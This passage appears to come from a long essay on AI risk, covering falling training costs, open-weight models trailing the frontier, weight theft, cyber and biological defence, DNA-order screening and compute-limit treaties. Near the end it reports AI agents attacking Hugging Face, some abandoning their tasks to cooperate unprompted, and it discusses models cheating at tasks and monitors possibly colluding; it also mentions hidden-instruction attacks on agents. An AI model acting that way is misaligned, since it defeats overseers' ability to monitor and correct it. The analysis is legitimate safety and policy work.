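
Other evidence favours lower numbers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that in 2025 Amodei guessed a gain of about four times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of using open-weight models to reach a fixed score on a hard science test has fallen by about 3.2 times a year, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. That is the cost of running models rather than training them, but better methods affect both. The Epoch AI article gives a best guess of ten times a year for training, with an 80% chance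 that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The cost of the billion-dollar model would fall to $1 million in ten years at the lower rate and in less than two at the higher rate.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese open-weight model released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that within a year another model would match its score with a twentieth of that compute. His critic disagreed with his method and predicted about a thirteenth. Both expected the compute that followers need to match an existing model to fall by much more than a factor of three in a year.

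Hobbyists may gain less than any of these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) trained old and new kinds of model at small scale and found that newer methods help more in larger training runs. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods might have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, compared with the 22,000 that Ho's 2024 study implies for the same period. But a million dollars buys millions of times more compute than 10¹⁶ FLOP, so this is little protection against a well-funded group.

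### Models that anyone can download

Someone who can download a good enough model doesn't have to wait for training to get cheaper. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. Its estimate the previous October was three months.

The lag seems to be slightly longer for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for a newer model, GLM-5.3, in October 2026. The two institutes used different tests, so their figures don't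 show that the gap grew again.

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Developers can train their models to do well on a public test, but not easily on questions they haven't seen. If the same correction applies to Epoch's index, the gap is nearly eight months instead of four. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was better at attacking software than any previous open-weight model but far behind the leading American models. It helped with the attacks without refusing.

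A model can be well behind the leaders and still be dangerous. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. It worked them out by studying security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Open-weight models also get easier to run. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year.

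Measuring the lag from a closed model's release also leaves out the time the developer has the model before releasing it. If a developer held a model for six months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and a downloadable model matched it four months after release, the developer would have had the new ability for ten months before the public could download it.

The lag is months rather than years because the followers are large companies too. CAISI puts the market value of Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, at $65 billion in July 2026. Such companies pay for the training and then release the models for free. The danger from small groups therefore depends heavily on whether a few firms keep publishing their best models. If they all stopped, attackers would keep the models they already have but would need to steal newer ones or wait for training costs to fall.

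### Why secrecy and high prices may only buy time

The history of cryptography shows how a government can lose control of a technology that is expensive to develop but easy to copy. During the Second World War, the US Navy paid about $50,000 for each Bombe, a machine for breaking German codes. For decades afterwards, governments and large institutions did most of the serious work on codes. In the early 1970s, British government researchers secretly invented public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. American academics discovered it independently a few years later and published it. Most people didn't have computers fast enough to use it until about the early 1990s, and by 2000 the US government had largely stopped trying to restrict it.

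Secret AI methods could spread in the same way, because researchers at other companies can rediscover them. But the spread of encryption was good because encryption mostly protects people, whereas AI can also help them attack. Encryption also costs little to use once a home computer can run it, while some uses of AI are expensive.

People who apply this history to AI often expect expert scientific advice to become cheap. In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that training a model to match human scientists might take 10³⁵ FLOP. They considered how much of the model's writing a judge would have to read to tell it apart from a scientist's. The judge has to read more when the match is closer. Similarly, it takes about a hundred times as many tosses to detect the bias in a coin that lands heads 51% of the time as in one that lands heads 60% of the time.

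In one forecast based on that figure, a leading company could afford such a model by the early 2030s, and the price would fall to a few million dollars by the end of that decade. The forecast assumes that the amount of effective compute a dollar buys triples each year, until total gains reach about 250-fold from better chips and about 10,000-fold from better methods.

The forecast's figures don't support its conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the scientist model would need nearly 5 billion times as much. At GPT-4's reported cost of up to $100 million, that comes to about $5 × 10¹⁷. The largest gain possible under the forecast is 250 × 10,000, or 2.5 million times, which would reduce the cost to about $200 billion. Even if GPT-4 cost only a tenth as much, the scientist model would still cost about $20 billion.

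The price could fall to millions only if the estimate of 10³⁵ FLOP is far too high, which it may well be. Human scientists become experts after reading a tiny fraction of what a language model reads, so there must be much more efficient ways to learn. But nobody knows when researchers will find them, so it is unwise to predict when expert-level AI will become that cheap.

#### What theft would change

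Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it, and the developer may not notice the theft because it still has its own copy. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its first Llama model, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan.

Even a government agency with excellent hackers can lose its tools this way. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published the US National Security Agency's software for breaking into Windows computers. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many people hadn't installed it. Attackers later used the software in NotPetya, an attack that spread from Ukraine and caused about $10 billion in damage.

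As training gets cheaper, more companies will own models worth stealing, and smaller companies will probably guard theirs less well. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others. With five companies, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With fifty, it's about 92%.

How far a stolen model spreads depends on who steals it. A government that steals one to compete with the United States has strong reasons to keep it from terrorists. But a criminal gang might sell copies to anyone, and one of the buyers might publish the weights.

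#### The period before a danger becomes common

Pilz and colleagues call the time between when a developer discovers a dangerous ability and when it spreads to malicious people the "critical period". Governments could use this period to prepare defences or to restrict chips and model weights.

Developers can lengthen this period by guarding their weights and keeping their methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Blocking other companies from training on a model's answers would slow distillation. None of this prevents independent discovery, and researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs.

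### What a small group still can't do with a cheap model

Anyone with the weights still needs chips to run the model, but running it for a single attack may cost little. Scher cites research in which AI developed working attacks on software for about $24 each. Even a model that had to run for a long time on each problem could cost a terrorist less than his laboratory equipment.

Cost becomes a barrier when an attacker needs an enormous workforce of AI copies. If 12 chips could run 20 copies (an invented figure), a million copies would need 600,000 chips, more than an ordinary criminal gang could buy, power or hide. So cheap training alone wouldn't let a lone attacker seize power.

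By the time a group can train or download today's best model, the leading developers should have better models and far more chips to run them on. Whether they can use that advantage to protect others depends on the kind of attack.

### Whether small budgets eventually catch up

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, argues that the leaders' advantage may eventually shrink (summarised in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI*, 2026). It compares two developers that each start with $1,000 for training. One multiplies its spending by 3.6 every year, while the "meek" one never spends more than its original $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and methods.

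The big spender pulls ahead at first. The gap later narrows, even though the big spender's budget keeps growing, because each extra dollar buys less improvement. The gap is the difference between the two models' errors in predicting text. Some of that error is unavoidable, since nobody can always guess the next word, and spending can at best reduce the rest to zero. The leader's advantage therefore can't be larger than the meek model's avoidable error, which shrinks every year as chips and methods improve.

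For example, suppose the leader always has 10,000 times as much compute as the follower, and every hundredfold increase in compute halves the avoidable error. The leader's avoidable error is then always a quarter of the follower's. If the follower's is 40 and the leader's is 10, the gap is 30. Once better technology has given both the equivalent of 10,000 times more compute, their avoidable errors fall to 10 and 2.5, and the gap shrinks to 7.5.

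The mathematics is sound, but the argument assumes that small differences in predicting text stop mattering, which may be false. A slightly better model could solve a problem that a slightly worse one can't, and in a contest a small advantage may decide who wins. Gundlach and his co-authors accept that their mathematical model may not hold in contests, or for AI that learns by some method other than imitating human writing. Developers already use one such method, reinforcement learning, which can teach AI models things no person has written down.

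Open-weight models have so far stayed close behind the leading models without clearly catching up. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap was about 7 points in October 2025 and 8 points in May 2026. This isn't a proper test of the argument, because the companies behind open-weight models have large and growing budgets.

### An earlier danger and a later one

If large developers encounter each danger first, the two main views may describe successive stages. In the first stage, only a few companies have the strongest systems, so any loss of control or seizure of power starts with those companies or whoever controls them. If the world gets through that stage, similar systems spread to other companies and states, and eventually to small groups.

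For advice on biological weapons, these stages could be less than a year apart. If open-weight models are about as far behind in biology as they are in hacking, people could soon download one that helps a would-be weapon maker as much as Anthropic says Fable 5 could. Nobody has published an equally good measurement of the lag in biology, so this is a guess.

Superintelligence might never spread, because the first system could kill everyone or leave its owner in permanent control. If neither happens, the risk of losing control will probably spread to more developers as the technology gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues point out that a careful developer might recognise that a system is uncontrollable and decide not to use it, but a less careful one might build the same thing later. The first developer's restraint would then only delay the disaster, unless researchers used the time to make such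 systems safe.

If the open-weight lag on private tests fell from around six months to one or two, and the difference in scores shrank too, that would suggest the gap was closing. So would a small team matching the previous year's best model for a few million dollars, especially without using a stronger model's answers. If the lag grew to a year or more, or the large Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, that would suggest the leaders were pulling away.

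Developers restrict their own models at a certain level of capability for fear that the models could help someone make biological weapons. People worried about lone attackers should pay more attention to when an open-weight model reaches that level, because it could be dangerous even if the leading models were years ahead of it.

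## Whether defence keeps up

An attacker with a dangerous model might do little harm if his targets have a better one. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their lead for defence. They reach each new ability first, so they can work out what harm it makes possible and build protection before weaker models catch up. Even if an attacker's model is equally good, the developers have far more chips, so they can run more copies or run them faster.

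Boaz Barak makes a similar argument using game theory in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Barak is a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity. Standard game theory assumes that both players know every move and can calculate as much as they like. In reality, a much more intelligent player can predict what the other will do and think of moves the other doesn't know exist. If intelligence increases with compute, and well-meaning people have most of the compute and use it wisely, they should win many contests that attackers would otherwise win.

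But intelligence doesn't help defenders if no good defence exists. Pilz and colleagues cite a review of military technologies which found that some, such as missiles, probably favour the attacker as both sides invest more. Whether defence keeps up may therefore differ between cyberattack and biology.

### Cyberattack

Software is insecure partly because companies earn little by making it secure. New features attract customers, whereas a flaw costs the company nothing until somebody exploits it, and even then other people often bear the cost. Barak cites TeX, which typesets documents, as a complex program with almost no bugs. Its author, Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed mistakes since. Few companies could afford to do that, but if AI made programming almost free, they wouldn't have to choose between adding features and fixing bugs.

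A software company also has some advantages over an attacker. It can search its own code for flaws before releasing it, and it can send one repair to millions of users at almost no cost. Barak hopes that AI will eventually make formal verification practical for large programs, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. Such a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once.

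How much a stronger model helps the defender depends on whether it finds the same flaws as the attacker's model. Suppose, as an invented example, that a program has 1,000 exploitable flaws, and the defender's model finds 95% of them while the attacker's finds 60%. If the attacker's model finds only flaws that the defender's also finds, the defender can repair them all first. If the two models find flaws independently, the attacker will find about 30 of the 50 that the defender missed, and may need only one.

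Barak thinks AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in the end, but that it could enable new kinds of attack in the short run because attackers may start using it sooner. A criminal can try a new tool on the day it comes out, while a hospital first has to make sure it won't disrupt patient care.

#### Systems nobody updates

A software patch protects only the people who install it. Barak notes that many hospitals and city halls can't afford full-time security staff to keep their systems up to date, which leaves them open to attacks like NotPetya.

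Publishing a fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was, as with GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. Suppose that every two weeks, half of the computers that still need a fix receive it. Attackers who take eight weeks to develop an attack will find about 6% still vulnerable (0.5⁴). If AI cuts that time to a day, they will find about 95% still vulnerable. The same AI could therefore make software safer for organisations that update immediately and more dangerous for those that don't.

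Barak expects AI to help slow organisations too. Even a small charity could have AI agents that install updates and watch its network day and night. But the agents couldn't update old equipment if its maker no longer issues updates. Attackers can also trick AI agents, for example with instructions hidden in a web page. Barak thinks that agents will become harder to fool, and that people and AI together may be safer than either alone because they make different mistakes. He also suggests that protecting many different systems may partly mean protecting the AI they share. A single repair to that AI could then protect all of those systems, though a successful attack on it could expose them all.

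These are reasons to expect defence to win, but they don't measure whether it is winning. A good test would be whether ordinary organisations fix serious flaws faster than attackers learn to exploit them. Barak recommends putting at least as much effort into helping defenders as into blocking attackers. This advice is easier to accept for cyberattacks than for pandemics, because people can usually repair the damage from a cyberattack.

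### Biology

Barak is less sure which side AI will favour in biology. He expects that open-weight models will eventually give attackers useful advice, so he sees refusals by today's models as a way to "buy time" for building other defences.

That time is harder to use against disease than in software. A company can repair its program before anyone attacks it, but doctors can't vaccinate people against a disease nobody has identified. Pilz and colleagues warn that even with a very capable protein-prediction model, defenders might not easily find a cure for something an attacker designed with a weaker one.

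Even after scientists identify a disease, testing and manufacturing a vaccine can take months. Moderna designed its covid vaccine within two days of scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but people outside the trials didn't receive it until December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved at most two days out of eleven months. AI might also speed up trials and manufacturing, but researchers would still have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond.

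The vaccine then has to reach most of the population. If each infected person would otherwise infect *R* others, an epidemic stops growing once the share of people who are immune reaches

1 − 1/*R*

An attacker has to release a disease only once, but stopping its spread can require vaccinating almost everyone. If each infected person would infect four others on average in a population without immunity (*R* = 4), 75% of people must be immune to stop the spread. If the vaccine makes only 80% of recipients immune, about 94% of people have to take it (0.75 ÷ 0.8).

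Detection and protective equipment are more promising, because governments can prepare them without knowing which disease is coming. If cases double every five days, noticing an outbreak 25 days (five doublings) earlier lets governments respond when there are 1/32 as many cases. A good mask filters out particles whatever virus they carry. Both would also help in a natural pandemic, so the money wouldn't be wasted if nobody ever attacked.

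But somebody has to buy the masks and get them to the people who keep food, water and hospitals running. Open-weight models have recently trailed the leading models by months. That is long enough to patch a browser, but probably not long enough to supply all those workers with masks, so governments would need to start before a developer announced that its model had become dangerous.

### Checking orders for DNA

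Biologists often buy DNA made to order. A careful supplier compares the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. The check is the same whether the customer got instructions from ChatGPT, a stolen model or a textbook, so it doesn't depend on controlling AI.

Compulsory screening of DNA orders has unusually wide support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that they also want suppliers to keep records so that investigators can trace orders. AI companies have little to lose by supporting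 this, since most of the burden falls on DNA suppliers, but some suppliers want it too. In *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack writes that his company and others already screen voluntarily, and that firms which skip the checks can take their business.

#### What American law requires

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a screening policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the government has tested, and report suspicious orders. Recipients who break the rules can lose their federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

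The rule's largest gap is privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, which it doesn't cover, so a cult spending its own money would be exempt. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will start screening all their customers anyway, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. The same article quotes the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, who points out that people can modify DNA without ordering it. Screening wouldn't have stopped Bruce Ivins, for example, because his laboratory already had anthrax.

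Congress could extend the requirement to everyone. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced in January, would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules, and the House has its own bill. Neither had become law by mid-November, and both will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its current term ends in January 2027.

American law also can't reach every supplier. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that American rules could spread because foreign firms want American customers, and notes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Access to American customers gives large exporters a reason to comply, but not a small supplier with enough customers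 elsewhere.

#### How much partial screening helps

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026), by Monrad, Janika and Tessa of the funder Sentinel Bio, sets a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030. If 80% did so, and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 28% chance of getting his order through (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). If he tried five suppliers and refusals had no consequences, the chance that at least one would accept would be about 81% (1 − 0.72⁵). If the first refusal led to his arrest, his chance would stay at 28%, so reporting suspicious orders is as important as refusing them.

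AI may also make dangerous orders harder to recognise. In October 2025, researchers reported that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past screening software in computer tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. They hadn't shown that the proteins would be dangerous. In this case defenders found the weakness first, and the screening companies distributed fixes before the study appeared, though they only had to repair software and didn't have to vaccinate anyone.

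### Whether open models would help the defence

Richard Ngo (2024) suggests in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI, that open-weight models might help defenders, although people who worry about terrorists usually expect them to help attackers. He says that states have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. Their armed forces will have powerful AI whether or not anyone publishes a model, so keeping models closed wouldn't stop them from using it, but could deprive other people of tools for defence.

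History supports his claim about states. In 1979, anthrax accidentally released from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people, whereas Aum Shinrikyo's deliberate biological attacks apparently hurt nobody. But the past may be a poor guide if AI makes enough of the steps in an attack easy, because small groups would then become the more likely source of harm, judging by Sandberg and Nelson's model.

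Another reply is that other countries can deter a state but not a suicidal cult. A government has cities to lose and leaders who want to stay alive and in power, and it would expect a contagious disease to reach its own people. A cult that wants everyone to die, including its own members, has none of these reasons to hold back. So it might be more likely to release a weapon, even if a state could make a much worse one.

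Deterrence is a good answer to the threat of deliberate attacks, but it doesn't prevent accidents such as the one in Sverdlovsk. It also works only if victims can identify the attacker. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, and investigators later had to map where the victims had been to show that they were downwind of the plant. A state that thought it could hide its responsibility might not be deterred.

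Even if states are the greater danger, that isn't enough reason for developers to publish their models' weights. A vaccine researcher can rent a closed model, and a developer can give trusted biologists a version with fewer refusals. Open weights mainly help defenders who can't get that access, such as scientists in countries where the company doesn't operate. A cult has more to gain from open weights than these defenders do, because nobody can refuse its requests or close its account. The case for wide access is stronger in cybersecurity, where the defenders include millions of organisations that no developer could vet individually.

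### When the strongest AI is the attacker

If defence keeps up, there is less reason to keep AI away from small groups. But the developers' own systems could still be dangerous, because the argument assumes that defenders have the strongest AI. If a developer loses control of its best system, that system becomes the attacker. It may also have the developer's chips, which would give it the advantages that Barak describes. A chief executive who used an obedient system to seize power would have the same advantages.

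Better security would still give a rogue system fewer ways to escape. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exploited flaws that a more thorough search might have found first. But a system much better at hacking than any before it could find flaws that every earlier model had missed.

The developer would then have to catch the problem internally, perhaps by using other AI to monitor the system. Barak is fairly optimistic about this because he thinks current models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning that when they misbehave, they cheat at the task or break a rule to complete it but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If that is right, a model assigned to monitor another has no reason to collude with it, and a developer can catch more failures by adding monitors.

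The July attack partly fits this description, since the agents were trying to pass their test. But some abandoned their own tasks to help the group, although nobody had told them to cooperate. None of them was acting as a monitor, so the attack doesn't show that monitors would join in, but it does make the monitors' independence harder to assume. Barak accepts that more capable models may start to scheme, and if the monitors joined in, adding more of them wouldn't help.

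## Controlling compute to stop dangerous systems being built

A developer that can't be sure of controlling its next system could decide not to build it, but by Yudkowsky's reasoning a rival would soon build it instead. People who think the danger lies with the developers therefore want governments to restrict something every developer needs, usually compute.

### Why compute is the usual target

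Training a model takes data, algorithms and compute. Copying a dataset, a training method or a finished set of weights costs almost nothing, so governments find these hard to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that chips are easier to control because they are physical objects. Large training runs are hard to hide because they often need thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. A supplier can refuse to sell chips, and an inspector can count the chips in a building and work out how many operations they can perform.

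Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. This concentration may not last, because China is developing its own supply chain.

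A government that controls chips can see who is building large systems, steer chips towards uses it prefers, and cut off a developer that breaks the rules. But Sastry and colleagues don't think this is enough on its own, because some dangerous systems, such as specialised military ones, may need little compute.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

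#### Limits on training

| Compute used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it first, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Illegal |

These limits are low. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much compute as they would allow. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead. They would allow exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology.

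#### Registering the chips

Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register every 90 days. The owners would keep their chips, though some might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

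The number 16 comes from the training limits. On fairly optimistic assumptions, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. The time they take to reach the level that needs approval is

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 625,000 seconds

or about a week. Reaching the illegal level would take a hundred times as long, about two years. Hobbyists could therefore experiment freely, but anyone trying to train a large model on unregistered chips would need a lot of patience or a much bigger cluster.

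The bigger cluster is the more serious problem, because 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the illegal level of compute in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that anything below 100 may be quite difficult to find. To catch a cluster of 1,000, they would also rely on sales records, tracking of new chips from the factory onwards, and whistleblowers, who could get asylum abroad.

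#### Checking what the chips do

The registered chips could still run existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish running models from training them. They could use cameras, measure electricity use, and rerun some of the jobs the owner had declared to see whether the results matched. Training also requires chips to exchange much more data than running a model does, so connecting them with slow cables would make large-scale training impractical. If inspectors couldn't be confident about what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

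This part of the plan is out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up AI research much. They warned that once a model could, governments would have to control how people ran it as well as how they trained new ones, which would be more intrusive and harder to check. A year later, by Anthropic's own measurement, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research. A treaty signed now would probably need those extra controls.

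#### Limits on research

Stopping large training runs isn't enough if better methods keep making small ones more powerful. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today will take 10²² in a little over four years (3⁴·² ≈ 100), and 16 unregistered chips will then be able to train it in a week. Eventually, ordinary home computers could be enough to train dangerous models.

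Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, that lets people train large models on scattered clusters, or that produces better AI chips. They would not restrict work on particular applications, such as drug discovery. Officials would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors inside some organisations. The top AI companies have perhaps 5,000 technical staff, so they think this is feasible, but they admit that a few people pursuing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers would be hard to detect.

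The United States has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946, even when private researchers produce it. American restrictions on cryptography are a less encouraging precedent for secrecy, since academics rediscovered the secret methods anyway. But those academics didn't need a large data centre to show that their idea worked.

#### Inspections and force

If a country suspected another of cheating, it could request an inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the coalition's approval. A council would decide whether to approve the inspection. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree. Each could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, though the other could still monitor it with satellites and spies.

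Governments would respond to cheating with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, they could sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb the data centre, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges and the air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons. A threat to bomb a data centre in China or the United States, which have nuclear weapons and the most advanced AI, would be much less believable. The treaty might therefore restrain a small country quite well, while the two largest powers would have to be restrained mainly by their own fear of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that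 neither government was frightened enough in 2025. They suggest starting with hotlines between the two countries and work on tracking chips.

### Higher limits, built into the chips

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, proposes much looser limits in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. He would cap the total compute behind any model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI draft's training limit. He would also limit how fast a system can run to 10²⁰ FLOP a second. Developers would have to report systems above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP a second.

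Keep the Future Human defines a model's total compute to include the compute used to prepare its training data. If another AI produced some of that data, the compute used to make that AI counts too. A company therefore couldn't stay under the limit by training a small model on a much larger model's answers.

A limit on computing speed makes sense if the danger comes from an artificial workforce, but this one is high. A model with 500 billion weights needs about 10¹² FLOP per word. At the limit, a system of connected copies could in principle produce 100 million words a second, as many as 50 million people, the population of Amodei's imaginary country, would produce if each spoke two words a second.

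Aguirre thinks his limits on compute could probably prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but accepts that they wouldn't stop all dangerous AI. So he would also make developers of systems that are highly capable, autonomous and general pay for any harm they cause, even if nobody could prove negligence. Executives could in some cases face criminal charges. These penalties give companies a reason to avoid disasters they would survive, but are less of a deterrent to a disaster that would leave no courts to impose them. Aguirre agrees that preventing the largest harms requires regulation.

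He would build much of the enforcement into the chips. A chip can hold a secret key that proves its identity, and it could stop working unless the authorities regularly renewed its licence. The authorities could also check its location by sending it a message and timing the reply. If the reply came within a thousandth of a second, the chip couldn't be more than about 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.

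Aguirre says current chips already have the features needed for a first version of his system. Scher and colleagues think the chips' owners could probably get around such controls, and expect it would take two to five years to make them secure against a determined government. Until then, they want inspectors where the chips are kept. If they are right, Aguirre's system could restrain companies that fear prosecution sooner than it could restrain a state.

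### Slowing down by agreement

Developers could also agree to slow down without a fixed limit on compute. A letter in July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, favoured slowing down by agreement. In September, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that outside evaluators work inside each developer, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries then cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

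Voluntary promises by companies could begin much sooner than a treaty, and companies could respond to what a model does rather than to how much compute it took. But a company could change its mind after signing, or refuse to sign and gain ground on the others. In Keep the Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre argues that peacefully stopping a race between companies takes government intervention, because no company feels able to stop while a rival continues. His doubts about voluntary promises seem justified, since OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators gave them less access than Altman had pledged.

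Governments have done little to limit how much compute developers can use. A 2023 American executive order required reports on large training runs, but the government later withdrew it. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, can keep a dangerous system off the European market, but it exempts military AI, and Aguirre complains that it doesn't stop anyone from developing a superintelligence.

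On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A few days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China, similar to the hotlines Scher and colleagues suggested. A hotline could help two governments manage an accident like the July attack, but it wouldn't prevent one.

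### Whether limits on compute would stop progress

Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a limit on compute might also slow the improvements that would otherwise undermine the limit. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the original researchers used for each and how powerful their hardware was. About half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible under a limit on total operations equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019.

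The transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, took little compute to develop. Its inventors ran their published experiments on one machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the computing power of a single H100. All those experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which an H100 working at half its capacity could do in a day.

The study leaves out failed experiments, which would have used additional compute, and covers only the first stage of training. A limit might therefore have blocked more innovations than Barnett estimated. But researchers with fewer chips would have used them more carefully or run them for longer. Experiments are also getting bigger. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and a strict limit will hinder much more research.

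Barnett concludes that limits on compute are unlikely to dramatically slow the development of better methods unless governments combine them with other measures. He also co-wrote the MIRI draft with three others, and his findings help explain why it restricts research as well as training.

#### Which innovations matter most

Half of the innovations needn't account for half of the progress. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, separate methods that help models of any size from those that help mainly at large scale. They compare methods by how much compute each needs to reach the same performance:

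gain = compute with the old method ÷ compute with the new one

For example, the best earlier model for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, about 23 times less compute. From this and a similar comparison, the researchers estimate that the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of 20 to 50, and they class it as a method that needs scale.

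They also trained small versions of GPT-2. Three methods expected to help at any size together produced a gain of up to 3.5. The methods expected to need larger models made the smallest ones worse, then roughly matched the older methods as model size increased. This fits the theory, but the models were too small to show the large gains it predicts.

Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, suggests that methods which need scale account for perhaps 99% of past gains. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) therefore expects limits on hardware to slow progress but not stop it, because they would make the biggest breakthroughs harder to find and test.

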